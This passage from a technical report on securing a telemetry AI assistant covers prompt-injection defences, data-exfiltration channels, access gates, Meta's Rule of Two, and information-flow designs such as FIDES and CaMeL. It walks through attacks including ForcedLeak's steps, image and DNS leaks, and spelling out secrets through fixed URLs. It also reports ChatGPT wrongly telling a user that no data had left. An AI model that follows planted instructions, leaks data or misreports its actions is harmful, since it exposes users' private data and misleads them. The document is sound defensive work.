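A cap on the number of rows returned, like a limit on web requests, slows the theft of a database but does little to protect a key. The cap has to apply to the whole incident, because if the shop allowed 100 rows per query, an assistant hijacked by prompt injection could send 50 queries and collect 5,000 rows.

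Some product limits resemble a security cap on what the assistant can read but serve another purpose. Datadog shortens long responses from its MCP server to avoid overloading the model, then tells the assistant how to request the rest. Its fair-use limit allows bursts of 50 tool calls in ten seconds. A company that wants a security limit has to add its own, and the platform team has to raise it when a complicated fault requires more evidence.

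Aggregates, such as counts and averages, can answer many questions without individual records. The shop's metric already shows 412 checkout timeouts in the EU without identifying any customers. Aggregates also usually keep planted text away from the model, because a count of errors by region contains no User-Agent strings. A count by User-Agent does, so the software must restrict which fields the assistant can group by.

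Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If 412 checkouts failed, and the total without customer 48213 is 411, that customer had one failure. Refusing to report small groups does not prevent this, because both groups are large. The shop would also have to stop the assistant from filtering by customer number. Someone who understands the data and the likely faults has to choose the permitted totals and revise them as the product changes.

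### Read-only tools

Read-only tools prevent an assistant compromised by prompt injection from deleting records or changing settings. They would also have prevented the ServiceNow leak, which depended on an agent writing stolen text into a ticket, but they do not stop leaks through images.

Removing a tool is more reliable than telling the model not to use it, since Llama often failed to follow such an instruction in LogJack. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84–96% of the security rules in developers' rule files for coding agents had no matching control in the surrounding software.

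Administrators have to review the tools whenever a vendor adds new ones. Datadog's *Permissions and Feature Access* advises customers to audit roles every quarter and update custom roles as Datadog releases features.

### A policy for the shop

The shop could combine these controls in one policy gate:

```
BEFORE STORING A LOG LINE
  remove passwords, login tokens and card numbers
  replace the customer number with a keyed code

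WHEN AN ENGINEER OPENS AN INCIDENT
  service   = the service the engineer selects
  period    = from 30 minutes before the first alert until now
  expiry    = 1 hour from now
  rows_left = 200
  sources   = error log, metrics, traces,
              customer database (totals only)

FOR EVERY REQUEST FROM THE ASSISTANT
  log the request and the engineer's name
  refuse if the credential has expired
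  refuse if the request would change anything
  refuse if the engineer may not read this source
  refuse if the source is not in sources
  if the source is the customer database:
      refuse unless the request is for a count or an average,
        grouped only by region or error type,
        with no filter on individual customers
      leave out groups of fewer than 20 customers
  restrict the request to service and period
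  return at most rows_left rows, then subtract them
  if refusing, state the reason
```

Suppose an engineer selects the checkout service and asks why requests are failing. The assistant reads 60 log lines, 10 metric readings and 20 traces. The traces show that the customer lookup is slow, so the assistant queries the database for the average lookup time in each of four regions. The gate allows these reads, which total 94 rows, and the assistant reports that lookups are slow only in the EU.

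Suppose one of the 60 log lines contains an instruction to collect customers' names and addresses, and the assistant follows it. It requests individual records from the customer database, but the gate blocks the request because the records are not totals. It then tries to group by customer name and to query a second customer database. The gate blocks both requests because customer name is not a permitted group and the second database is not on the list.

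The attacker can still get the assistant to read the remaining 106 rows of permitted data and try to send out all 200. If redaction missed a login token in those rows, the attacker may get it. The planted line can also still distort the diagnosis. Even so, at the prices used earlier, the value of the data the attacker can reach falls from $415,000 to about $3,000, plus the value of whatever the database totals reveal.

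### The cost of narrow access

The honest query worked because the shop had guessed correctly which sources a checkout fault would involve. Zhao and colleagues explain why such guesses often fail. In their example, a new release of a payment service stores too much in memory and slows down. The checkout service retries its slow payment calls, and the extra traffic makes the delays worse. An assistant confined to the checkout service might respond to an alert about the delays by recommending a restart there, which would leave the faulty payment release in place.

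The shop could also let the assistant read data from every service that checkout calls directly, which would cover this case but not longer chains of calls. Or it could let the engineer approve another source during the investigation. The approval prompt should show the source and time period from the request itself, because planted text may have influenced the assistant's explanation of why it needs the data.

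A restriction can also mislead the assistant if it looks as if there is no data. In Datadog, a person who charts a metric they aren't allowed to read sees a blank graph, as though nothing matched the query. An assistant that received an empty result could conclude that a service had no errors. Under the shop's policy, each refusal includes a reason so that the assistant can report that it did not check.

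AppOmni, Datadog and ServiceNow all recommend narrower access, but their guidance doesn't include measurements of how much this reduces diagnostic accuracy. A company could estimate the loss by replaying past incidents with full and with restricted access. The comparison would understate the loss if the company had chosen the permitted sources after learning what caused those incidents, so it should set the policy first and test it on incidents that happen afterward. It would also need a fairly large sample. If the assistant found the cause of 30 out of 40 incidents with full access and 27 of those 30 with restricted access, the difference could easily be due to chance.

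### Controls in Grafana, Datadog and Sentry

The three vendors document different amounts of control over reading and different records of what an assistant did:

| | Grafana Assistant | Datadog | Sentry's MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply | The user's | The user's for the MCP server; autonomous agents have their own | Those the user grants at sign-in |
| Ways to narrow reading | Permissions for each data source | Restricted Datasets and filters on each role's logs | Choice of tool groups; sessions limited to one organisation or project |
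| Ways to prevent changes | Separate roles for reading and writing | Administrators can switch off write tools, or restrict each AI client | Leaving out tool groups |
| Audit record | Changes, under the user's name | Each MCP call's tool, arguments, user and client | Not described in the MCP guide |

Datadog documents the most detailed controls, although some depend on how a company connects its assistant. Its autonomous agents cannot read a Restricted Dataset until an administrator grants access, but an outside assistant connected through MCP can read whatever its user can. The investigation agent can also post its findings to Slack or Jira, according to Datadog's *Integrations and Settings*, so an administrator who grants it access to restricted data needs to consider who can read them there.

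An assistant's access to Sentry depends largely on what users accept when they connect it. Sentry lets them choose groups of tools, mainly to keep irrelevant ones out of the model's context. SecureAuth, whose product connects agents to Sentry, reports that the authorisation screen opens with four permission groups already selected, so a hurried user may grant more than the task needs. To use the MCP server, companies that run Sentry on their own servers need a token that includes permission to change projects, teams and events.

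None of the documented audit records would fully explain an injection. Grafana Labs says its audit logs do not contain full chat transcripts. Datadog's MCP server never receives the prompt or the model's reasoning, so its record can show that the assistant searched for customer addresses but not which log line led it to do so. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the source and trust level of each piece of text that enters the model's context, in a store the agent cannot alter. An investigator could then trace a suspicious query back to the text that preceded it.

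Automatic investigations need particular attention, because an outsider who causes enough errors may be able to start one without any employee asking a question. Datadog's list of audited events includes tool calls in investigations that a person starts, but not in those that an alert starts. By default, each alert rule can start one automatic investigation a day, with no organisation-wide limit.

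## Limiting what the assistant can contact

Even under the shop's access policy, an attacker who hijacks the assistant can try to send out 200 rows of data and any login token that redaction missed, so the shop also needs to check outbound requests. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger calls the external channel the only part of Microsoft's Copilot where enforcement is realistic, because no fix reliably stops a model from following planted instructions.

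A telemetry assistant is easier to confine than Copilot because the company can restrict what the assistant reads, and the assistant rarely needs to contact outside servers. Most of the links it gives engineers lead to the company's own dashboards, so the allowlist might need only a dozen servers.

### Cleaning the answer

An output cleaner removes or disables external images and links in an assistant's answer before anyone sees it. Salesforce uses one in Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. According to PromptArmor, the Salesforce web app replaces any web address that isn't on a trusted list with fixed text.

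Cleaning the answer can stop leaks through images and clickable links, and through chat previews if it runs before the answer reaches the chat program. It has no effect on pages that the assistant's server fetches while working on the question, because those requests go out before there is an answer to clean.

Copilot's cleaner missed a less common way of writing an image address in EchoLeak, as Reddy and Gujral describe, and in SearchLeak it ran after the browser had already requested the image. A safer cleaner would build the displayed page from a short list of permitted elements, such as paragraphs and tables, and show everything else as plain text. It would also check each part of the answer before displaying it, which would delay the text slightly.

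A cleaner also needs a rule for addresses that the model found rather than invented. Glean, which sells an assistant for searching company documents, lets administrators trust addresses that a tool returned, and it never removes those addresses from an answer. This makes sense for document search, where the links lead to the company's own files. But an attacker can write addresses into logs, so a company should not extend that trust to log search or other tools that return text from outsiders.

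### The browser's Content Security Policy

If an image gets past the cleaner, the browser's Content Security Policy can still block it, because the browser checks the request itself, regardless of how the answer expressed the image. A telemetry assistant's page could allow images only from the company's own servers.

The policy covers only web pages served with it, so it doesn't apply when the same answer appears in Slack. It also doesn't stop an engineer from clicking a link, and it can't affect requests the assistant's server makes.

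### Why allowlists fail

A trusted site may redirect visitors to another site, and OpenAI points out that checking only the first address will miss this. Browsers apply a Content Security Policy again after each redirect, so they block an image that redirects from a listed server to an unlisted one. Software on the assistant's server doesn't check redirects this way unless its developers add the check.

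Relays are harder to catch. In the Copilot attacks, Teams and Bing passed data to the attacker without redirecting the browser. The listed service made the second request from its own servers, where the browser couldn't detect it. To find relays, a company has to learn what each listed server will do on request, which is difficult when someone else owns the server.

Some trusted sites also let anyone use them to collect data. Willison described such a case in the email program Superhuman in January 2026. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can store data from a simple web request, including a request for an image, so an attacker could create one and have the victim's browser submit private emails to it. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

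Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives the same domain as its example of an address to trust. The instructions are for connecting a company's Google Drive, where the same leak may not be possible, but they show how an administrator might naturally add a domain that strangers can also use. The shop could avoid the problem by copying the few outside images it needs to its own server.

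Domains can also change owners. ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that Noma Security reported to Salesforce in July 2025, used a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had lapsed. It was still on the allowlist, and anyone could buy it for about $5. The Hacker News (2025) gives the steps:

1. The attacker fills in a company's Web-to-Lead form, which potential customers use to ask about a product, and puts instructions in the description field.
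2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new enquiry.
3. Agentforce carries out the employee's request and the hidden instructions, and looks up sensitive information about other potential customers.
4. It sends that information to the lapsed domain in a request for an image.

Like the error log at the online shop, the form accepted text from anyone, and an employee would eventually ask the assistant about that text. The Content Security Policy allowed the image request because the domain was on its allowlist.

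Salesforce took back the domain and began enforcing an allowlist on the addresses its agents generate. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates the change to 8 September 2025 and says an administrator must approve each external address in advance. The allowlist blocks unapproved domains, but it would not block another approved domain whose registration later lapsed. The shop could reduce that risk by giving every entry an owner and an expiry date, and by checking who holds the domain's registration before renewing the entry.

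### A proxy that checks every address

Requests from the assistant's own server can go through an egress proxy, a separate program that makes outside requests on the assistant's behalf. At the shop, the proxy could handle each request like this:

1. Split the address into its parts, including the server name, and refuse any address that programs might read in more than one way.
2. Compare the server name with the allowlist, and refuse unlisted names without looking them up.
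3. Look up the network address for a permitted name. Refuse it if it belongs to one of the company's internal systems, because an outsider could otherwise use the assistant to reach them.
4. Connect to the network address it has just checked.
5. If the reply is a redirect, return to step 1 with the new address.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because looking up a domain name can itself send data out. Step 4 avoids a second lookup because whoever controls the domain could return a harmless network address for the check and a different one for the connection.

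Step 1 is meant to prevent the mistake in GrafanaGhost, where the check and the browser interpreted the same address as pointing to different servers. Web addresses allow many old shorthands and unusual spellings, which programs can interpret differently. It is safest for the same program to check the address and fetch it. Where that is impossible, as with images that a browser loads, the checking software should build a new address from the parts it approved and discard the original.

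Some products also load images through a proxy to hide the user's network address from outside sites. This doesn't prevent a leak, because the proxy still passes on the full image address, including any data in it. Without an allowlist, the proxy would send that data to the attacker, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

### Network rules and name lookups

A proxy checks only the traffic that goes through it. If the assistant can run code, that code may try to bypass the proxy by connecting directly. A firewall on the assistant's servers can block every outbound connection except those to the proxy, the model provider and approved MCP servers, though an approved MCP server still receives whatever the assistant sends it.

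Many companies forget that a server can also send data by looking up a domain name. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a leak from the container in which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked the container's direct internet access but left name lookups working. When a program looks up a name, the request can travel through several servers until it reaches the one responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain runs that server and can read whatever the program wrote in front of the domain name.

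In the demonstration, a user gave a custom version of ChatGPT a file of laboratory results and asked what they meant. ChatGPT sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as unable to send data out, so it did not classify the lookups as a transfer. Replies to the lookups could also carry commands, which gave the researchers remote control of the container.

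Instructions reached the model through a custom GPT or a prompt the victim pasted in, rather than a log. OpenAI had already identified the problem internally and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that attackers exploited the problem.

A lookup carries less data than a web request. Suppose a name has room for 200 characters of data and the attacker uses 32 different characters, because lookups don't reliably preserve capitals. Each character carries 5 bits, so one lookup carries 200 × 5 = 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is enough for a 40-character key, but stealing 100,000 bytes would take 800 lookups, compared with 67 of the web requests in the earlier calculation.

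The shop can close this route without losing anything it needs. Because the proxy looks up outside names, the assistant's servers can use a name service that answers only for internal systems. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the vendor has to make these changes.

### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

ChatGPT users open pages from all over the web, so a short allowlist would block much of what they ask for. In January 2026, OpenAI described a safeguard that checks the whole address instead of the site. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses without access to any user's conversations or accounts. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, it looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

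The reasoning is that an address which existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it. If an attacker has the model add a customer's name to the end of an address, the resulting address will almost certainly be new, and the safeguard will block it. The safeguard also doesn't require anyone to decide which sites are trustworthy.

This safeguard does not stop an assistant from leaking data through its choice of which fixed addresses to open, the method Radware used in ZombieAgent. Rehberger notes in Embrace The Red that a large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and that OpenAI acknowledges this bypass in its paper on the safeguard. He suggests making the bypass harder by caching each page for a few minutes or by refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would hide repeated characters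 from the attacker.

An attacker with more pages could largely avoid that obstacle. Lower-case letters and digits form 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs, so a site with that many indexed pages could assign one page to each pair. ChatGPT could then spell out a 40-character key in 20 visits. About 86% of random keys would contain no repeated pair, and Rehberger's measures would not affect them. A limit on the number of visits to any one site would be more effective, although an attacker could spread the pages over several sites.

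OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the URL itself, and says the safeguard does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions. The protection also depends on every product using it. Rehberger recalls that OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, was missing from the iPhone and Mac apps.

The rule would need changes for telemetry. The shop's dashboards and repair guides are not on the public web, so a crawler would never have reached them and every link to them would trigger a warning. Engineers also paste log lines into chats. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for that session, which would include an attacker's address in a pasted log line.

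Ayush Paul found a different kind of flaw in Anthropic's rule for Claude. As Willison explains, Claude could also open links on pages it had already fetched. One page included the claim that AI assistants had to spell out their user's identity by following links one letter at a time, and each new page offered another set of letters. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The attacker's server could create these pages as Claude moved through them, so OpenAI's crawler would probably not have seen them and OpenAI's rule would have blocked most of the links. Anthropic has stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links on fetched pages.

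### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, in February 2026, and Willison (2026) reported in June that it was becoming available to personal accounts. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI says no live browsing request leaves its network. This also stops the leak through fixed addresses, because a site's owner cannot see which stored copy ChatGPT reads.

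OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up: ChatGPT may not show images from the web, cannot download files, and loses its Deep Research and agent features. During an outage, the loss of live web pages might matter most to an engineer, because a stored copy of a supplier's status page could be hours old.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In company-managed workspaces, it also doesn't automatically turn off connected apps or MCP servers. OpenAI advises administrators not to let an app write anything if an outsider might see the result. OpenAI also says the mode cannot guarantee that no data will leave.

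### Microsoft's defences

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Its filter for injected instructions is probabilistic. Microsoft relies more on deterministic measures to prevent exfiltration, such as blocking Markdown images and certain untrusted links. It also requires the user's consent for some actions. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

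Microsoft says it fixes each reported flaw and looks for variants of it. Even so, Varonis got an image request out of Copilot in June 2026, almost a year after Microsoft published this account. The conversion that made images harmless was deterministic, meaning it always ran, but it ran too late. A deterministic control can guarantee only what its designers specified, and they had not specified that the conversion must finish before display.

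Microsoft describes blocking particular ways of sending data, while OpenAI checks a property of the address, however the address was produced. OpenAI's approach should work better against a new way of embedding an image, provided the product checks every request. Neither approach removes the smallest leaks. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether the assistant called a tool learns one bit of information.

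### Asking the user

If the gate cannot determine whether to allow a request, it can hold the request until the user decides. The approval prompt should show which server will receive the request and exactly what data it will get. As with approvals for extra data sources, ordinary software should take both details from the request itself, not from the model's description of it.

ChatGPT already has prompts of this kind. Check Point Research shows one for custom versions of ChatGPT that displays the destination and the data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that when the company's software detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user that information or blocks the request. The same check covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research.

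A prompt helps only if the user can read what it shows. The ShadowLeak researchers had the model encode an employee's name and address, and an engineer would not have recognised them in the result. The gate should refuse long strings that it can't decode instead of asking the user about them. A prompt is even less useful against fixed web addresses, because each one contains no private data and looks harmless by itself.

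Users may also stop reading confirmation prompts. OpenAI warns that frequent prompts can train people to click through them, and gives this as a reason to avoid strict site lists, but it offers no measurements. Salesforce accepted more prompts in exchange for better protection. In two August 2025 notices in its *Security Advisories*, it added confirmation to ten named actions, including cancelling orders and resetting passwords, and warned customers that its agents would ask for confirmation more often. The notices include no information on how carefully people read the prompts.

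Frequent prompts could make engineers much less likely to catch an attack. With 200 exposures a month and a 1% follow rate, the shop faces about two attempted leaks a month. Suppose 300 harmless requests also trigger prompts, so engineers read only one prompt in five. If they recognise 90% of the attacks they read about, they stop 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of attempts, and the monthly chance of a leak falls only from 87% to 81%.

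If an allowlist handled the harmless requests and engineers read every remaining prompt, they would stop 90% of attempts and the chance would fall to 18%. The reading and recognition rates are invented, but the comparison suggests that the shop should remove unnecessary prompts before trying to improve the wording of the rest.

### Watching outbound traffic

Monitoring can reveal a leak that the gates missed. Useful signals include:

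- a request to a server that the assistant has never contacted before
- an address that is unusually long or contains random-looking text
- many lookups of different names under one domain
- repeated visits to pages on one site in an odd order
- a browser report that the Content Security Policy blocked an image

A leak through an image is hard to detect because browsers request images constantly. The request comes from an employee's usual computer, and encryption hides everything in the address except the server's name. If the request goes through a relay, even that name belongs to a trusted company. Varonis describes SearchLeak and Reprompt as extremely difficult for security teams to detect.

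Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* suggests that Copilot customers search their old logs for unexplained requests to Bing's image search. This is worth doing, but employees who search for pictures create similar records. If the shop's staff made a million image requests a month and an alarm wrongly flagged one in 1,000, investigators would have to sort through 1,000 false alarms to find about two real attempts.

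The output cleaner and the proxy are better places to monitor requests, because the full address is visible there before encryption. They can also record which question led to the request and which data sources the assistant had just read. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a security blog post, argues for detection at this point because there are far fewer ways to fetch an address than to phrase an instruction.

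The shop could also put a fake API key in one of its logs and raise an alarm if the key appears in an outgoing address. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it, so false alarms should be rare. The alarm would miss a key the model had encoded. It also would not protect a real key that left in the same request, so the shop would have to replace any real key the assistant had read.

### The shop's gates and channels

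Suppose the shop runs the assistant on its own servers and allows it to contact only the shop's dashboards and a few documentation sites. In the table, "blocked" means the gate stops requests to unlisted servers if it works as intended. A listed server that forwards requests to other servers can defeat any gate that depends on the list. The table leaves out monitoring because it detects leaks but doesn't stop them. The shop can also turn off Slack's previews for the assistant's messages.

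| Channel | Output cleaner | Content Security Policy | Egress proxy | Network and name-lookup rules | User confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the browser | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open | Open, unless images wait for approval |
| Link that an engineer clicks | Blocked | Open | Open | Open | Depends on the engineer |
| Link preview in a chat program | Blocked, if cleaning comes before posting | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless the message waits for approval |
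| Page fetched by the assistant's server | Open | Open | Blocked | Blocked | Depends on the engineer |
| Name lookup by the assistant's server | Open | Open | Open, if code can bypass the proxy | Blocked | Open |
| Call to an approved MCP server | Open | Open | Open | Open | Depends on the engineer |

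## Rules that tie outbound requests to what has been read

The gates in the previous section check where a request goes or how the assistant wrote it. They allow a call to an approved MCP server even if the assistant has just read the customer database. A session rule takes into account what the assistant has read during a session, which is one run with a single context. The assistant may read private data or contact outsiders, but once it has read both private data and text that an outsider could have written, the gate refuses its outbound requests or holds them for approval.

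Bilal and colleagues propose giving each level of autonomy its own read tools, write tools and gates that the agent cannot bypass. A session rule is a gate of this kind, except that what it allows changes during the session.

### The rule as a state machine

```
STATE     THE SESSION HAS READ            OUTBOUND REQUESTS
CLEAN     neither kind of data            allowed
OUTSIDE   text an outsider could write    allowed
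PRIVATE   private data                    allowed
BOTH      both                            refused or held

CLEAN     reads outside text   ->  OUTSIDE
CLEAN     reads private data   ->  PRIVATE
OUTSIDE   reads private data   ->  BOTH
PRIVATE   reads outside text   ->  BOTH
```

"Allowed" requests must still pass the allowlist. Ordinary software tracks the state, so planted text cannot change it. The only way to leave the BOTH state is to start a new session with an empty context.

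At the online shop, the engineer's question about checkout might go like this:

1. The session starts in CLEAN. The assistant reads the checkout metrics, which the shop has labelled as neither private nor outside text, so the state stays the same.
2. It reads the public error log and moves to OUTSIDE. One line contains an instruction to collect data from the customer database and put it in an image address.
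3. It opens the payment company's status page, and the gate allows this. If the assistant tried to contact the attacker now, it would have no customer data to send.
4. It asks the customer database for average lookup times and moves to BOTH.
5. It writes its answer and, following the planted line, adds the image. The gate removes the image, and the engineer sees only the text.
6. The engineer asks it to send its findings to the payment company through an approved MCP server. The gate holds the call and shows the engineer what it would send.

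A fetched page also counts as outside text, so a session in PRIVATE can open one outside page, after which it is in BOTH and cannot open another. This limit would have stopped the Reprompt attack on Copilot after its first page, although the first request would already have sent out the victim's username. A note saved by a session in OUTSIDE also counts as outside text for any later session that reads it.

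### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, gives a general version of this idea. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If it needs all three and cannot start again with a fresh context, it should run only under supervision, usually with human approval. For this rule, Meta drew on the lethal trifecta and on a 2019 rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under the Chromium rule, programmers may combine any two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, but not all three (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

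Meta's properties describe what an agent can do, so a developer can choose a pair before the agent reads anything. At the shop, an assistant with B and C could change production settings but would read only records that outsiders cannot write. An assistant with A and C could read public text and browse the web, but only in a sandbox without customer data. Only an assistant with A and B could answer the engineer's question. It could read both the error log and the customer database but would need approval to send anything out.

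Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. For example, it can start with web access and no private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. The state machine makes this switch automatically.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers damage that the lethal trifecta leaves out. But he noticed that Meta's diagram labelled every pair "safe", including the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state. An agent with that pair can do harm even without access to private data, and he thought an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

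Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it requires a company to decide which systems are sensitive. The shop might not consider its status page sensitive, since everything on it is already public. But an attacker who could edit that page through the assistant could send customers to a fake payment site. Willison nevertheless considered the rule the best practical advice available, because adaptive attackers had easily beaten published defences.

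The rule does not address misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta treats as a less serious outcome. A telemetry assistant that follows the rule could therefore still mislead engineers about a break-in. Meta also acknowledges that the rule suits background processes poorly when human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. An investigation triggered by a 3 a.m. alert is one such process.

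### Labels that follow the data

The state machine keeps one record for the whole session. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning described mathematically in 1976, instead labels each piece of data. These labels are called taints because anything derived from the data inherits them.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for trust and another for confidentiality. Data is either trusted or untrusted. For confidentiality, the label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can list the people allowed to read the data. When software combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into *z*, it computes

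```
label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)
```

The symbol ⊔, called a join, means the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, and mixing public and secret data gives secret data. With lists of readers, only people on both lists may read the result:

| Data at the shop | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Line from the error log | Untrusted | Ana, Ben, Cem |
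| Total from the customer database | Trusted | Ben, Cem, Dee |
| Answer based on both | Untrusted | Ben, Cem |

Before each outbound call, a policy gate can then check whether the assistant decided to make the call in a trusted context, meaning before any untrusted text reached the model. It can also check whether everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows outbound calls that pass either check.

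Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to send a customer total to an outside auditor. If the assistant has not read any outside text, the request passes the trust check, because the decision to send it must have come from the engineer. If the assistant has read the error log, the request fails both checks. The assistant can still send its answer to Ben, who may read everything the answer is based on. An image request to an attacker's server also fails both checks, since the attacker is not an authorised reader.

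This is more precise than the state machine, which would also hold the message to Ben if it treated messages to colleagues as outbound. However, the confidentiality check alone does not stop an injection. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker could still influence the call, and that the check only prevents the data from reaching the wrong people.

Labels are hard to use with language models. Ordinary software can track a number through a calculation, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output. The safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything in the context, so a single untrusted log line makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

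### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a second, isolated model reads untrusted text. At the shop, it would work as follows:

1. The log search returns several lines. Software labels each field, marking the timestamp as trusted, for example, and the User-Agent string as untrusted.
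2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the planning model's context. It stores any field with a stricter label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what it contains, much as a person can forward a sealed envelope.
4. If it needs information from the text, it sends a question to the isolated model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which inherits the labels of the text.
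5. The planning model can open a variable if it has to. The contents then enter its context, which takes on their label for the rest of the session.
6. Before every tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against the policy and refuses calls that break it.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES, but the researchers reclassified them after reading the runs. Across all the designs, the reclassified cases included calls that the gate had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that only altered text. The count of zero therefore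 means that no attack broke the policy, though planted text may still have had an effect.

The checks also stopped many honest tasks. These are GPT-4o's completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| Design | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
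| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed 84% of tasks without protection, the ordinary agent with checks completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. FIDES did worse in travel because the policy already permitted many of those tasks and GPT-4o struggled to use variables correctly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

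Many of the lost tasks required the agent to act on what it had read. In several banking tasks, for example, the agent had to open a file and follow the instructions inside. Opening the file made the context untrusted, so the gate refused to schedule a payment. The gate worked as intended, since it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

Hiding text can also make an agent decide on less evidence. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large amount and changed the password without opening the transaction's description, which FIDES had hidden. AgentDojo counted this as a success. A telemetry assistant could similarly blame a slow database without reading the error message that would have ruled it out.

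### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) also combines labels with the Dual LLM pattern, but its planning model writes a program. For the shop, the steps would be:

1. The planning model receives the engineer's question and writes a program that calls the necessary tools.
2. Other software runs the program and keeps the results in variables, so that untrusted text never enters the planning model's context.
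3. Where the program needs information from free text, an isolated model extracts it.
4. Labels follow the data through the program, and the software checks them before each tool call.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL differs from FIDES mainly in that its plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and accept tighter restrictions afterwards. No log line, planted or genuine, can therefore add a step to CaMeL's plan. An engineer can decide to query the customer database after seeing a slow customer lookup in a trace, but CaMeL would have to include that query in its program before reading the trace.

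Kolluri and colleagues, citing FIDES and CaMeL, say that defences of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it requires the protected agent to work without human help but lets the unprotected one act as though somebody had approved every step.

### What the guarantees assume

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover an attacker who controls an MCP server or writes its tool descriptions. They also don't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a model that misunderstands the question and sends a permitted but unwanted message.

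The labels also have to be correct. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing in advance where every attack would appear. A company labelling its own logs doesn't know this, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted gives an attacker a way past the checks.

They mention that a company could run a document through an injection filter and then mark it as trusted, but warn that this may weaken the guarantee. This approach would be a poor choice for telemetry, because the filters Shah tested missed almost all the attacks hidden in log entries.

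FIDES also prevents only direct flows of data. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the private data behind its decisions. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this because that would block nearly every publicly visible call after the agent had read anything secret. Their model also excludes timing and the size of network messages.

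### Prudentia and later designs

Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built on FIDES in 2026, keeps the same checks but shows the planning model the labels and each tool's policy. The model must give a reason for opening a variable before it does so. It can also prompt the user to endorse a particular piece of untrusted data, which marks the data as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving all ten jobs separately.

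They counted how many tasks each design completed without any approvals, and how many approvals its completed tasks needed in total. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the AgentDojo results were:

| Design | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
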